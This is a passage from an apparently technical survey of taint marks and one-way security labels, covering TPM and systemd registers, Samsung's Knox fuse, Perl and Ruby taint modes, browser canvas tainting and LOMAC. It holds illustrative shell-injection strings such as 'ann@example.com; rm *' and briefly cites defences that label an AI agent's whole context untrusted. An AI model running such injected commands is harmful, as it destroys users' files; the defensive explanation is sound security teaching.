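Werling and colleagues recommend a PIN as the minimum for machines with a separate TPM chip, because an attacker cannot find the PIN in a log. For new designs they recommend a TPM inside the processor package, which has no external reset to attack. Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the chip does not help against this attack, because the event log remains readable. Hiding the register values would help, but remote attestation needs them. For data centres, the Trusted Computing Group's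 *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (draft, May 2026) proposes a defence against devices that an attacker inserts between the processor and a separate TPM.

#### Registers that software can delete

Because the TPM has only 24 PCRs, systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux machines, creates extra registers in the TPM's permanent storage. They follow the same extend rule as ordinary PCRs. One of them records which users have logged in since the machine started. But anyone with access to the TPM can delete one of these extra registers and recreate it with a value of zero. The developers of systemd acknowledge that this "defeats the whole point of them".

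Their remedy has two parts. First, systemd allows the initial write to an extra register only during early start-up. The TPM enforces this by checking register 11, which systemd uses to record how far the boot has progressed. If an attacker deletes and recreates the register later, nobody can make the initial write, so the attacker cannot fill it with false measurements.

The extra registers are easy to delete, so the attacker might instead recreate one with looser rules. Systemd therefore also computes a name for each extra register by hashing its public settings, including its rules. During start-up, it extends that name into the ordinary register 9, which is much harder to reset. A register with different rules has a different name, so a verifier can see that it does not match the name extended into register 9.

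### Samsung's Knox fuse

The *Knox Warranty Bit* in Samsung's phones, named after the company's security platform, is an *e-fuse*, a component that a chip can change electrically once and never change back. Its value is 0 when the phone leaves the factory and 1 after the fuse blows, and no restart, reinstallation or software update can reset it.

According to Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security*, the phone blows the fuse when it detects an unsigned kernel or when someone has disabled a critical protection such as SELinux, which restricts what each program may do. Samsung's support page *Why do I see ‘Your device is not authorized …’* gives two causes in more everyday terms: *rooting* the phone, which means gaining full administrator control over it, and installing system software that Samsung has not certified. If a signature check fails during start-up, Samsung's software either blows the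 fuse, which records the event, or stops the boot, which keeps the code from running.

The record is permanent for much the same reason that Johansson gives for wiping a hacked computer. Unapproved software may leave a weakness that survives restarts and updates, even after the owner restores the official software. Samsung wants to prevent a company phone from returning to what it calls a "seemingly compliant state" after it has run such software.

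The mark does not show who installed the software or why. Encyclopedia.pub quotes a 2013 post in which Samsung's Peng Ning says the fuse's "sole purpose" is to record that software outside Samsung's control has been on the device. A phone whose owner briefly tried a home-made version of Android gets the same mark as one that was attacked.

#### What the phone loses

The phone still works as a phone, though possibly only after a factory reset. The lasting losses are these:

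- The phone can no longer read any data that it protected with keys tied to the device, including an existing Knox container, the encrypted area that holds work files.
- It cannot create a work profile, which separates an employer's apps from personal ones.
- Samsung Pay and Knox's cloud services no longer work on it.

The data loss is the hardest to get around because Samsung uses the fuse's value to decrypt the keys, rather than relying on a program to check the fuse and refuse access. Once the value changes, decryption fails and the data stays on the phone, but nobody can read it. This resembles sealing, except that Samsung's description includes no recovery password and no one can reseal the key to the new value.

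Samsung's one remedy is to replace the phone's main circuit board. The new board has an unblown fuse, so the Knox services work again. For most security purposes, the phone is then a new device, and the replacement does not recover data locked to the old board.

#### A fuse that sets a minimum version

Samsung uses other fuses to store the version number of the oldest boot loader that the phone will accept. According to a Samsung white paper, certain updates raise this number, and nothing can lower it. The phone then rejects every older version, even those with valid signatures. This solves the problem that PCs have with their list of forbidden code, because one number excludes any quantity of old boot loaders. However, an owner cannot return to the earlier version if the new one has a fault.

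The minimum software version that these fuses enforce can only rise, but the fuses do not change the phone's own standing. A higher minimum does not affect a phone that runs current software. This is a better use of a permanent mechanism than the Warranty Bit, because an owner whose phone falls below the minimum can usually fix the problem by installing the update.

#### The cost of a mistaken trip

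Even a small error rate matters when a mark is permanent, because false marks accumulate. Suppose a phone has a 0.1% chance each month of blowing its fuse by mistake. After three years, the chance that it has done so is 1 − 0.999³⁶, or about 3.5%, which is 35 phones in a fleet of 1,000. If a monthly restart cleared the mark, only about one phone in the fleet would carry a false mark at any time. The 0.1% is invented, and Samsung's real rate is probably far lower, since the fuse responds to fairly clear events such as a missing signature. A permanent mark needs a trigger about that clear, because a detector that only estimates whether something looks suspicious would permanently mark many healthy devices.

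Errors also do more harm with a fuse. After a false alarm from BitLocker, the owner has to find the recovery password. If a Samsung phone's fuse trips by mistake, the owner needs a new circuit board and loses any data that existed only on that phone. The fuse also gives an attacker who can start an unapproved kernel an easy way to do lasting damage, even without reading any data.

Samsung's support pages conflict on whether installing an older version of Android can trip the bit. According to the July 2023 page on unlocking containers, returning to a previous version will not trip it. *My Knox cloud services solutions don't start*, from January 2024, lists installing an "older or unofficial" version as a cause. The later page may mean only older versions that the phone does not accept, but it doesn't specify this. An administrator who wants to undo a bad update on a few hundred company phones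 would need to know which page is right before starting. According to the 2024 page, some people learn that the bit is set when the enrolment program opens, closes without an error message, and records the reason in a diagnostic log.

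## Taint mode in Perl and its removal from Ruby

The Linux taint value and Samsung's fuse each describe a whole machine, while *taint mode* in the programming language Perl marks individual values inside a running program. It marks data that arrives from outside and stops the program if a marked value is about to reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command. Ruby, another programming language, copied the idea and added a setting called `$SAFE`, which for years a program could raise but not lower. Ruby's developers have since removed both taint marking and `$SAFE`.

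### How a mark spreads and what it blocks

Perl turns on taint mode automatically when a program runs with the privileges of someone other than the person who started it. A programmer can also turn it on with the `-T` option, which Perl's security manual, *perlsec*, strongly recommends for servers and web scripts. Tainted data includes command-line arguments, environment variables (settings a program inherits when it starts), directory listings and everything the program reads from files. Text the programmer wrote into the program itself is clean.

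Perl propagates marks crudely because testing every input to every operation would be slow. If an expression uses any marked value, Perl may mark the whole result. After `$bad = ($arg, 23)`, for example, `$bad` is always 23, but it is marked if `$arg` was. An empty string cut from a marked value is also marked.

The program stops when a marked value reaches a command that starts a shell, or an operation that changes files, directories or processes. Suppose a web form asks for an email address, and the program sends a welcome message with the line below, where `send-welcome` is an invented mail command.

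```perl
system "send-welcome $address";
```

An attacker types `ann@example.com; rm *` into the form. Without taint mode, Perl passes the whole text to the shell, which treats the semicolon as the end of one command. The shell sends the message and then runs `rm *`, which deletes the files in the current directory.

With taint mode on, Perl marks `$address` because it came from the form. Joining it to the clean text `send-welcome` produces a marked string. When that string reaches `system`, Perl ends the program with an "Insecure dependency" error before the shell receives anything. A harmless address causes the same error, because Perl checks only whether the string is marked.

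Perl would also stop a version of this program that contained no outside data, unless the program first set `PATH`, the environment variable that lists the directories to search for commands. Whoever starts the program can choose its `PATH` and could point it at a directory containing a fake `send-welcome`. The program has to set `PATH` to directories that other users cannot write to.

Taint mode's mark is an integrity label and does not protect confidentiality. Taint mode leaves some sinks unchecked, including printing and opening a file for reading. A privileged program can therefore open a secret file that the user has named and print its contents without any error.

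### Clearing a mark with a pattern

The welcome program has to use the address eventually, so Perl provides a form of endorsement. The program matches the address against a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes which texts to accept, and parentheses in the pattern capture part of the match. Perl treats the captured text as clean, on the assumption that the programmer wrote the pattern as a check.

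An example in *perlsec* uses the pattern `/^([-\@\w.]+)$/`, which accepts only text made up of letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots. The pattern `/(.*)/` accepts any line of text. Both clear the taint mark, because Perl does not check how restrictive a pattern is.

| Text from the form | Result with `/^([-\@\w.]+)$/` | Result with `/(.*)/` |
|---|---|---|
| `ann@example.com` | clean | clean |
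| `ann@example.com; rm *` | rejected | clean |
| `ann+news@example.com` | rejected | clean |
| `--help` | clean | clean |

The stricter pattern stops the attack, but it also rejects valid addresses that contain a plus sign. It accepts `--help` because hyphens have no special meaning to the shell, but `send-welcome` might treat that as an option rather than an address. *Perlsec* still advises listing the permitted characters rather than the forbidden ones, since a programmer can easily forget a dangerous character.

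Some real programs use patterns that match anything. A Perl library for i3, a program that arranges windows on a Linux screen, used `/(.*)/` to clear the mark on `PATH`. In a code comment, the developers acknowledged that this circumvented the check and explained that users might have set `PATH` themselves to run i3 from an unusual place. The library then removed relative directories from `PATH`, which gave some protection, but Perl would have accepted the value without that step. The developers later deleted the code.

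Perl checks the pattern itself in only one case. If a program uses the computer's language settings to decide which characters count as letters, a match that relies on `\w`, the symbol for letters, digits and underscores, leaves the mark in place because those settings come from outside the program.

A further weakness is that the mark has only two states, while text can be safe for one use and dangerous for another. SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that taint mode does not record whether a program cleaned a text for a web address or for a text field. SEI therefore advises against taint mode for scripts that interact with the web, where *perlsec* strongly recommends it. SEI is right that a cleared mark does not show where the text can safely be used. But taint mode still catches cases where a programmer forgot to check the text at all, so the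 objection is a stronger argument against relying on taint mode alone than against using it.

### Marks that disappear by other routes

A *hash* in Perl is a table that stores values under text keys, and the keys never carry taint marks. Programmers often remove duplicates from a list by using each item as a key and then reading the keys back. If the list came from a web form, this also clears every mark, and the programmer may not notice.

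Add-on modules such as Taint::Util can remove a value's taint mark without a pattern match. This is arguably better than using `/(.*)/`, because a reviewer can search a program for calls to `untaint`, whereas a match-anything pattern looks like ordinary text handling.

*Perlsec* also describes a way to avoid clearing the mark. The program starts a child process, which gives up its special privileges and then performs the risky operation. A hostile file name can still cause the child to open the wrong file, but only one that the ordinary user could already open.

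Taint mode itself is much harder to remove than the marks it puts on data, because once it is on, it stays on for the rest of the program's run. It also has to start early. An O'Reilly guide to Perl shows the error "Too late for -T", which appears when the -T option is in the program's first line but missing from the command that started Perl. Taint checking covers the entire program, and data that arrived before it began would presumably have no mark.

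Add-on modules provide an exception even here. *tainting* (2021) was meant to switch taint mode on or off for one block of code, but its documentation calls it broken because it makes the switch while Perl is compiling the program, and tainting happens while the program runs. The documentation recommends another module, Taint::Runtime, which makes the switch at run time.

The obligation to check is therefore the irreversible part of the design, while the mark on any one value lasts only until some code clears it. This suits the situation *perlsec* addresses, in which the programmer is honest but the users may not be. Only the programmer can clear the mark on text that a user types into a form. For code whose author might be hostile, *perlsec* instead suggests the Safe module, which runs code in a restricted compartment, but warns that this is not bullet-proof either.

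### Influence through a branch

Taint mode follows data through expressions but not through decisions. Suppose the web form also has a field called `action`, and the program contains these lines:

```perl
if ($action eq "delete") {
    unlink "orders.txt";
}
```

Perl's taint mode stops `unlink` from deleting a file if the file's name is tainted. In this example the name is a constant in the program, so Perl allows the deletion even though untrusted input determined whether it happened, through what is called an implicit flow.

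Perl also does not carry taint from the condition of a ternary operator to its result. After `$result = $tainted_value ? "Untainted" : "Also untainted"`, `$result` is clean. *Perlsec* describes this as an exception to the rule that one tainted value taints the whole expression. It explains that the line is equivalent to an `if`/`else` statement whose branches each assign a constant, so tainting `$result` would make no sense.

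That position is reasonable in a simple case like this. A choice between two constants gives the outsider one bit of influence, and a menu of eight gives three bits. The programmer wrote all the options and can make sure each is acceptable. But the bits add up if the program branches repeatedly. It could compare each character of a marked text with every character in a clean alphabet and, whenever two match, add the clean one to a new string. The new string would contain the same text but carry no mark.

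Perl could close this gap by marking everything that happens inside a branch that depends on marked data, as Fenton's Data Mark Machine did, but this would undermine Perl's approved way of clearing marks. A program might test an address against a pattern and send a message only if the test succeeds. The sending would then happen inside a branch that depends on marked data, so the rule would block the action that the check was supposed to permit.

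Calling a function whose name is stored in a variable is more dangerous, because Perl does not check whether the name is tainted. If the name comes from a form, an attacker may be able to choose `POSIX::system`, which runs external commands. *Perlsec* leaves it to the programmer to limit the possible names.

A Perl programmer can at least find and inspect the branches. A language model does not separate copying from deciding, because any text in its context can affect every word it produces. Costa and colleagues therefore put a trust label on the whole context.

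### Ruby's one-way safe level

Ruby split Perl's taint mode into two parts. It always marked objects from outside and whatever a program derived from them, but the marks blocked nothing until the program raised `$SAFE`. *Programming Ruby* (2001) lists five levels, each of which kept the restrictions of the levels below it:

| `$SAFE` | What the level added |
|---|---|
| 0 | No checks (the usual default) |
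| 1 | Dangerous operations refuse marked data |
| 2 | Ruby refuses to load program files from places that anyone can write to |
| 3 | Every new object carries a mark, and code cannot clear marks |
| 4 | Code cannot change unmarked objects, so untrusted code can run in a sandbox |

The book's example is a web calculator that runs whatever a visitor types as Ruby code. A visitor enters `system("rm *")` and deletes the site's files. At level 1, Ruby would have raised an error instead of running marked text as code.

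In Ruby, unlike in Perl, text captured from a marked string by a pattern match kept its mark, so a programmer who had checked a value had to call `untaint` explicitly. At level 3 or above, that call failed, so code at those levels had no approved way to clear a mark.

A program also could not lower its `$SAFE` level. The function that handled changes to `$SAFE`, printed in the *Ruby Hacking Guide*, compared the requested level with the current one and raised the error "tried to downgrade safe level" if the request was lower. Each *thread*, one of several sequences of instructions that a program can run side by side, had its own level. A program could start a new thread, raise that thread's level to 4 and run untrusted code there while the main thread stayed at 0.

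This protection applied only to code written in Ruby. Many Ruby libraries contain parts written in C, and C code could bypass the function and change the stored level directly, as a kernel module can change the Linux taint value.

### Why Ruby's developers removed both

The safe levels needed a check in every operation that could do harm, and every operation that derived one object from another had to pass on the taint mark. A security notice from Ruby (2005) describes a flaw that let code bypass both the marks and the levels. GraalVM's *Security*, part of the documentation for another implementation of Ruby, mentions many such vulnerabilities, including some that came back after developers had fixed them. Ruby's own security guide called `$SAFE` "inherently flawed" because a single missing check could compromise the whole system.

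Kosaki opened the debate in 2011 with *$SAFE should be removed*. Yukihiro Matsumoto, Ruby's creator, replied the next year that he had never claimed `$SAFE` gave strong security, but that it was still useful as advice to programmers, especially at level 1. He was willing to give up level 4. In 2013, Maeda reported in *Remove $SAFE* that Matsumoto had agreed to drop `$SAFE` from the next version, and named a diary program as the only application that used it. Another developer replied that his company's software had relied on level 4 since about 2006 to stop badly written plug-ins from destroying users' files, though he wouldn't have trusted it against malicious ones.

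The strongest disagreement in that discussion was over level 1. Nathan Zook said this level would have prevented a recent series of attacks on Rails, Ruby's main web framework, because Ruby would have refused to run marked text as code. Charles Nutter, a developer of JRuby, a version of Ruby that runs on Java, answered that this assumed the marks were still in place after the text had passed through thousands of lines of code with few tests. Nutter had also found that removing the taint checks made some small operations 10–15% faster. He thought permissions should attach to the running code rather than the data, so that no object could get around a restriction by having its mark cleared. Zook doubted that programmers who ignored five simple levels would manage a dozen finer permissions correctly.

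Ruby 2.1 removed `$SAFE` level 4, and Ruby 2.3 removed levels 2 and 3. Ruby then dropped the rule that a program could raise its level but never lower it. In *Make `$SAFE` process global state and allow to set 0 again*, Sasada argued that nobody used the setting correctly and that keeping a separate level for each part of a program slowed Ruby down. Matsumoto agreed that level 1 was closer to a warning than a security feature. According to Ruby's code history, its developers made the change on 28 December 2017, and they announced in the notes for version 2.6 that programs could set the level back to 0.

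Naruse (2019) made the final proposal, *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, on 29 August 2019. Naruse ran a small program on Rack, the layer through which most Ruby web applications receive requests, and found that text from the web address arrived unmarked, so level 1 would not have blocked it. This supports Nutter's side of the earlier argument, at least for web applications in 2019. Naruse concluded that the mechanism took too much work to maintain for what it offered, and the other core developers agreed.

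### Removal without an alarm

Jeremy Evans carried out most of the removal, which affected about 25 code repositories. Ruby 2.7 kept the `taint` and `untaint` methods but made them do nothing, and it treated every object as untainted. In Ruby 3.0, `$SAFE` became an ordinary variable, and Ruby 3.2 removed the taint methods.

The intermediate stage was risky for any old program that checked whether a value was tainted before using it in a command, because Ruby 2.7 always reported that it was not. Daniel DeLorme, who took part in the discussion, preferred removing the check to having it always return false, because calling a missing method causes an obvious error. Ruby printed a warning whenever a program used `$SAFE`, but it showed warnings about the taint methods only to programmers who had turned on verbose warnings.

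Perl's developers faced the same choice when they considered making taint mode optional. *Making Taint support optional in Perl* (2021) estimated that supporting taint mode slowed some programs by about 10%, whether or not they used it, and called it a candidate for removal because so few people used it. Perl's *Configure option for not including taint support* proposed a way to build Perl without it. Thousands of add-on packages had tests that requested taint mode, mostly without needing it, so rejecting the request with an error would have prevented people from installing them. The proposal instead had Perl silently ignore the request, which would leave any program that did depend on taint mode unprotected without warning. *Building perl without taint-mode* (demerphq, September 2022) confirmed that the option existed but that whoever built Perl had to select it.

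Ruby did not replace taint marks with another language feature. Its security guide had already recommended running untrusted code in an operating system sandbox, which limits what the whole program can do. This is a sound replacement for level 4, because the restriction no longer depends on a check in every Ruby function, but it only partly replaces level 1. A sandbox could stop the welcome program from deleting files it has no reason to touch, but the program must be able to send email, so an attacker who gets it to run a command could send email too.

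## The tainted canvas in web browsers

Perl lets a programmer clear a mark because taint mode is designed for honest programmers. Browser makers can't assume that a web page's author is honest, since anyone can publish a page. If a page draws another site's image on a *canvas* without that site's permission, the browser marks the canvas, and the page's code can't remove the mark without erasing the picture.

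A canvas is a rectangular area of a web page that the page's code, or *script*, can draw on, for example to make a graph or a game. Each canvas has a *bitmap*, a grid that stores the colour of every pixel. A script can normally read the bitmap as well as draw on it.

### Showing an image without reading it

Browsers identify where content comes from by its *origin*, which combines the protocol, host name and port in its address. A page at `https://shop.example` can display an image from `https://photos.example`, but the page's script is not allowed to read the image's pixels because the two have different origins.

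The restriction is needed because a browser can send the user's login cookies when it requests an image, and the image that comes back may be private. Suppose a bank serves a chart of each customer's balance as an image, and a customer who is still logged in visits a hostile page that embeds the chart. Showing the customer their own chart does no harm, but if the page's script could draw the chart on a canvas and read the pixels, it could send the balance to whoever runs the page. MDN's *Use cross-origin images in a canvas*, a guide for web developers, gives this kind of leak as the reason for the rule.

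The mark on a canvas is therefore a confidentiality label, not an integrity label like Perl's. It means the bitmap may contain something the page is not allowed to read.

### The origin-clean flag

WHATWG's *The canvas element*, part of the current HTML standard, gives each canvas bitmap an *origin-clean flag*. The flag starts as true and turns false when a script draws an image from another origin without permission. Developers call a canvas *tainted* when its flag is false.

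In the example below, a page at `shop.example` has a canvas of the default size, 300 by 150 pixels. The page has loaded its own logo and a photo from `photos.example`, which has not given permission.

```js
ctx.drawImage(logo, 0, 0);     // draws the page's own logo
canvas.toDataURL();            // works
ctx.drawImage(photo, 120, 0);  // draws the foreign photo
canvas.toDataURL();            // SecurityError
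```

The first call to `toDataURL()` returns the picture as text, which the script could save or send to a server. The third line also succeeds, and the user sees the photo next to the logo. But that line sets the flag to false, so the last line fails with an error. `toBlob()`, which produces an image file, and `getImageData()`, which returns the colour values, would fail too. The browser blocks the script from reading any part of the canvas, including the corner that contains only the page's own logo.

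A script can still draw on a tainted canvas, and the user can still see it. The browser blocks only the operations that would let the script read the pixels, so a page that just displays a collage works normally. Some designs for AI agents similarly let an agent read private data but not send anything out.

The mark depends on how the browser obtained an image, even if the image is the same. A browser test on Searchfox, a site for browsing source code, loads two images from one address, one with permission and one without. The export works after the script draws the first image but fails after it draws the second.

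Every export method needs its own check. W3C's *html5/spec Overview.html,1.5478,1.5479* (January 2012), a change to an earlier version of the standard, made sure that `toBlob()` respected the flag. It also put the checks directly into the steps for the export methods, so that browser developers would be more likely to include them. Ruby's safe levels also needed a complete set of checks, but a canvas has far fewer operations to cover.

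### Painting over the image

The script might now try to remove the photo by covering it:

```js
ctx.fillRect(0, 0, 300, 150);  // fills the canvas with black
canvas.toDataURL();            // SecurityError
```

All 45,000 pixels are black, so exporting them would reveal nothing about the photo. The browser still blocks the export because the flag records what the script has drawn, and the browser does not inspect the current pixels.

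Inspecting the pixels safely would be hard. A half-transparent rectangle leaves a dimmed version of the photo underneath, and a blur spreads the photo's colours into neighbouring pixels. A browser could in principle keep a separate mark for each pixel and update it with every drawing operation, but this would take more memory and processing, and any mistake could leak private data. One flag for the whole canvas is much simpler, but it makes the browser refuse some harmless exports.

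The flag must also carry over when a script copies the pixels. According to WHATWG, `createImageBitmap()`, which makes a reusable copy of an image, gives the copy the same flag as the original. Drawing a tainted copy on a clean canvas then taints that canvas, by the same join that combines other labels. Mozilla recorded a gap in this propagation in Firefox as CVE-2018-18511, and discussion of the patch was about whether the patch passed the flag on correctly.

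Copies made before a canvas is tainted stay clean. WPT, a collection of tests that browser makers share, includes *security.pattern.canvas.timing.cross*, which covers patterns, small images that a script repeats to fill an area. The test requires a pattern made from a clean canvas to stay clean even if the canvas is tainted later. A pattern made before the foreign image arrived cannot contain any of it.

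### Whether a reset restores the flag

Setting a canvas's width or height erases its contents, even if the value doesn't change. The question of whether this should also restore the flag has been answered both ways.

In June 2008, the editor of the HTML standard added a note that even changing the canvas's width or height does not reset the flag (Hickson, 2008). Taylor's test of this rule, *Canvas test*, is still in the code of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser. It draws an image, checks that export fails, changes the width from 50 to 100, and checks that export fails again.

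The current standard gives the opposite answer. WHATWG explains that when a script changes the width or height of an ordinary 2D canvas, the browser clears the bitmap and resets the flag. In the example, this makes export possible again:

```js
canvas.width = canvas.width;   // erases the canvas
canvas.toDataURL();            // works, but returns a blank image
```

The wording has a small gap because the sentence about the flag is in an explanatory section, which does not bind browser makers. The formal reset steps clear the bitmap, the current path and the drawing settings, but do not mention the flag. For another type of canvas, the steps that Mozilla quotes in its bug report explicitly set the flag to true when the bitmap becomes blank. For 2D canvases, the shared WPT test *security.reset.cross* leaves little doubt about the intention, since it requires a reset to restore the flag. An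 earlier version of that test, in a code review from Chromium, the project behind Google Chrome, still had the 2008 rule.

The reversal probably explains a puzzling bug report. Kilzer (2010), in *HTML5 Conformance Test failure*, reported that WebKit failed the reset test. A commenter found in 2011 that it passed, and another found in August 2022 that a preview version of Safari failed, and suspected that something had broken. Safari may have kept the flag all along while the test changed. A third commenter noted that keeping the flag after a clear did not appear to be a security bug. It isn't one, because an unnecessary mark on a blank canvas exposes nothing. In May 2026, van Kesteren (2026), in *Set origin-clean when canvas 2D context is reset*, submitted a change to WebKit to restore the flag, and the project accepted it the next day.

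The case for the newer rule is that a reset destroys the pixels that justified the mark. Painting over the canvas may also destroy them, but the browser would have to check whether it had, whereas a reset always blanks the whole bitmap. The older rule also gave little protection, since a script could always create a second canvas, whose flag would start as true.

Resetting a canvas is cleaner than restarting a tainted Linux machine, because a restart leaves the disk as it was. The script could never read the foreign pixels, so it cannot have saved them elsewhere. It may still hold the photo as an image object, or a pattern made from it, but drawing with either taints the canvas again.

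### Permission from the image's site

Some pages, such as a photo editor that opens pictures from a separate hosting service, have a good reason to export a foreign image. In April 2010, Charles Pritchard proposed a method called `resetOriginClean`, which would let a script ask the browser for extra privileges and, if granted them, set the flag back to true without removing the picture. Zbarsky (2010), in *Canvas 2D Context Proposal*, replied that Mozilla would almost certainly refuse to implement it.

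Hickson (2010), in *Canvas 2D Context Proposal*, asked who would grant the request. Users can't make an educated decision, the browser can't know in advance what is secure, and "the author can't be trusted". This leaves the site that supplied the image, the only party likely to know whether the image is private.

Browsers let that site decide through *cross-origin resource sharing*, or CORS, which lets a server state which other sites may read its files. Sicking (2010), in *Canvas 2D Context Proposal*, suggested that drawing an image should not taint the canvas if the image passed the CORS check when the browser fetched it. Sicking preferred this because users don't have to decide what is safe.

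Both sites have to take part. The page sets the `crossorigin` attribute before loading the image, and the image's server adds an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header to its response. The header names the permitted site or contains `*`, which permits any site.

| Page requests permission | Image's site grants it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | image appears and taints the canvas |
| no | yes | image appears and taints the canvas |
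| yes | no | image does not load |
| yes | yes | image appears and the canvas stays clean |

The second row can surprise developers, because even if the server allows cross-origin use, the image taints the canvas unless the page requested it with the `crossorigin` attribute. Getting permission later does not clean a tainted canvas. The script has to load the image again with the attribute set, then draw it on a new or reset canvas.

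In the usual "anonymous" setting, the browser requests a foreign image without the user's login cookies. The bank in the earlier example would then be unable to tell which customer the request came from and have no reason to return a customer's chart. This makes `*` fairly safe for public pictures, and MDN shows a server configuration that applies `*` to every common type of image file. The same configuration would be risky on a company's internal server that relies on outsiders being unable to reach it, because an outside page can reach the server through an employee's browser.

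This is a form of declassification by the data's owner. It happens before the drawing, so the browser never sets a mark that someone would later have to clear.

WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, is stricter and does not let a page use an image from another site at all without that site's permission. A WebGL page supplies small programs that process each pixel, and it could time them to work out the image's colours without exporting anything, so blocking export would not be enough to protect the image. Bidelman (2011), writing for Google's Chromium project, acknowledged that the new restriction would break some existing content. Google had begun encouraging image hosts such as Flickr to grant permission through CORS, and its own photo service, Picasa, already did.

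### Bugs that taint a clean canvas

A browser can also set the flag when no foreign image is involved. While feeding Firefox random operations, tsmith found that applying the filter `invert(1%)`, which slightly inverts colours, made the next export fail (*SecurityError when calling toDataURL()*).

A Firefox developer first closed the report as invalid, reasoning that the filter had put the canvas into "write-only" mode, so the export should fail. Another developer reopened it and asked why a filter that used nothing from another site had tainted the canvas. The first developer had checked only that the browser enforced the taint, not whether the taint was correct. The problem went away in Firefox 51.

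In *document.domain causes canvas to become dirty*, wojjie described another Firefox bug that was harder to avoid. It affected a website that set `document.domain`, a property that lets related subdomains share access. Once a page had set the property, even to the value it already had, Firefox treated the site's own images as foreign, so drawing one would taint even a new canvas. Internet Explorer, Chrome, Safari and Opera handled the page correctly. Mozilla had known about the problem since 2010, but a developer explained that fixing it meant reworking the browser's fundamental security architecture.

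WebKit's version of the rule was stricter than the standard. It tainted a canvas whenever a script drew a video that came from more than one origin, even if those origins had given permission. Video services commonly spread one video across several mirror servers, so this affected ordinary sites. Avenard (2022), in *Canvas' security should not take into account Single Origin*, pointed out that the standard requires only that the page have CORS approval to read the data. WebKit accepted a fix in November 2022.

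## LOMAC: processes that lose privileges after reading untrusted data

LOMAC, a security add-on that Timothy Fraser wrote for Linux, marks a whole running program, or *process*, as untrusted once it reads untrusted data. The process can then no longer change the system's important files. Canvas tainting in a browser is narrower, because the script that drew on the canvas keeps its other powers.

### Strict integrity and the low-water mark

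The rule comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that K. J. Biba wrote for a US Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. Earlier work on the project had dealt with who could read secret information, and Biba considered who could alter information. A database of transport routes, for example, may be harmless for many people to read, but military planners would depend on it in an emergency. It therefore needs a low secrecy level and a high integrity level, which a single label can't express.

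Biba gave every process and every file an integrity level and compared several policies. Two of them matter most here. Both forbid *writing up*, so a process may change a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own. They differ in what happens when a process tries to read a file below its level. Under *strict integrity*, the system refuses the read. Under the *low-water mark* policy, the system allows the read and lowers the process:

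new process level = min(old process level, data level)

For example, a process at level 3 that reads a level 2 file drops to level 2. If it then reads a level 3 file, it stays at level 2, because min(2, 3) = 2. This is again the join of two labels, with numbers instead of "trusted" and "untrusted".

Both policies prevent untrusted data from reaching a more trusted file, even through a chain of processes. Suppose process A reads file 1 and writes file 2, and process B then reads file 2 and writes file 3. Under either policy, A's level after the read is no higher than file 1's. A can write file 2 only if file 2's level is no higher than A's, so file 2 is no more trusted than file 1. For the same reason, file 3 is no more trusted than file 2. Biba proved this for chains of any length.

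Strict integrity stops a trusted process from reading many files, but the process keeps its level after a refusal and can continue. The low-water mark policy lets the process read anything, but it may then lose access to files it still has to change. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because the only way to recover was to restart the process, and he recommended strict integrity.

The report also describes a version that blocks nothing. Each file and process has a "corruption level", the lowest level of anything that could have influenced it. The level resembles the Linux taint value, except that it covers individual files. Biba thought this version would help with audits but would not prevent damage.

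### How LOMAC assigns levels

Fraser chose the low-water mark policy, which Biba had advised against. In *LWM*, a message to developers of a secure version of the FreeBSD operating system, Fraser (2000) explained, "I wanted compatibility first and quality of protection second". Under this policy, the kernel can assign levels automatically, so users never have to choose one.

Fraser announced a partly working prototype in *LOMAC v0.1* (1999). *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a later version with two levels. The high level contains the system's programs, libraries and configuration files, along with the processes that start and run the machine. The low level contains users' files, downloads and programs that communicate over the network.

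A file's level depends on its location and never changes. LOMAC determines the level from a list of 25 rules, using the most specific one that applies. For example, `/home/httpd`, which holds a web server's files, is high, while everything else inside `/home` is low.

A process starts at the level of the process that created it, and its level can only fall. LOMAC treats every network connection as a low file, so a program drops to low when it first receives data from the network. An ordinary user's *shell*, the program that accepts typed commands, drops almost immediately because it reads a low settings file from the user's home directory. LOMAC therefore doesn't need a list of users or of programs that use the network.

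LOMAC cannot tell whether a process that read hostile data still works properly or is now controlled by an attacker, so it demotes the process in either case. Costa and colleagues apply the same rule to the label on an AI agent's whole context.

LOMAC enforces these rules by intercepting *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It checks the levels, lets the kernel carry out the call, and then updates the levels. Early versions checked a file name in the program's own memory, and the kernel then read the name from there again. A program could pass the check with a permitted name and swap in a forbidden one before the kernel read it. Fraser fixed this by making LOMAC copy the name once and give the kernel that copy.

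### A root shell and a hostile download

Suppose an administrator logs in at the machine as *root*, the Linux account with full permissions. Root's home directory is high, so the shell stays high after reading its settings from there. The administrator then runs `fetch`, an invented download program with a flaw that a hostile server can exploit.

| Event | Shell | `fetch` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
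| The shell starts `fetch` | high | high | `fetch` inherits the shell's level |
| `fetch` reads the server's reply | high | low | LOMAC allows the read and demotes `fetch` |
| The attacker takes over `fetch` and tries to add an account to `/etc/passwd` | high | low | LOMAC refuses the write |
| `fetch` starts another program | high | low | The new program starts at low |
| `fetch` saves a file in `/home/ann` | high | low | LOMAC allows the write |

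Linux alone would have permitted the change to `/etc/passwd`, because `fetch` runs as root. With LOMAC loaded, an operation must pass both LOMAC's checks and the usual Linux permission checks. According to NAI Labs' project web page, *LOMAC*, a low process running as root can do no more to the high part of the system than any other low process.

The shell has not read any low-integrity data, so the administrator can keep using it to manage the machine. If the administrator uses it to run the file that `fetch` saved, Linux has to read the file first, so the new process also drops to low integrity.

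### Programs that LOMAC never demotes

Some legitimate programs have to do what LOMAC forbids. For instance, `pump` receives network settings from a remote server and writes them into the system's configuration files, and `syslogd` collects messages from low processes and writes them to the high system log. LOMAC has a short list of trusted programs like these and never demotes them.

The list also includes `sshd`, which lets administrators log in remotely. Without this exception, `sshd` would drop to low when it first read from the network, and every shell it started would be low too. An administrator could then log in as root but not change a configuration file.

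Another trusted program, `lup`, copies low files into the high part of the system. An administrator might check a downloaded update and then use `lup` to install it, which is a form of endorsement. Trusted status protects a program from demotion but never raises its level. If a low process starts `lup`, `lup` also runs at the low level and can't write to the high part, so a compromised low process can't use it to promote its own files.

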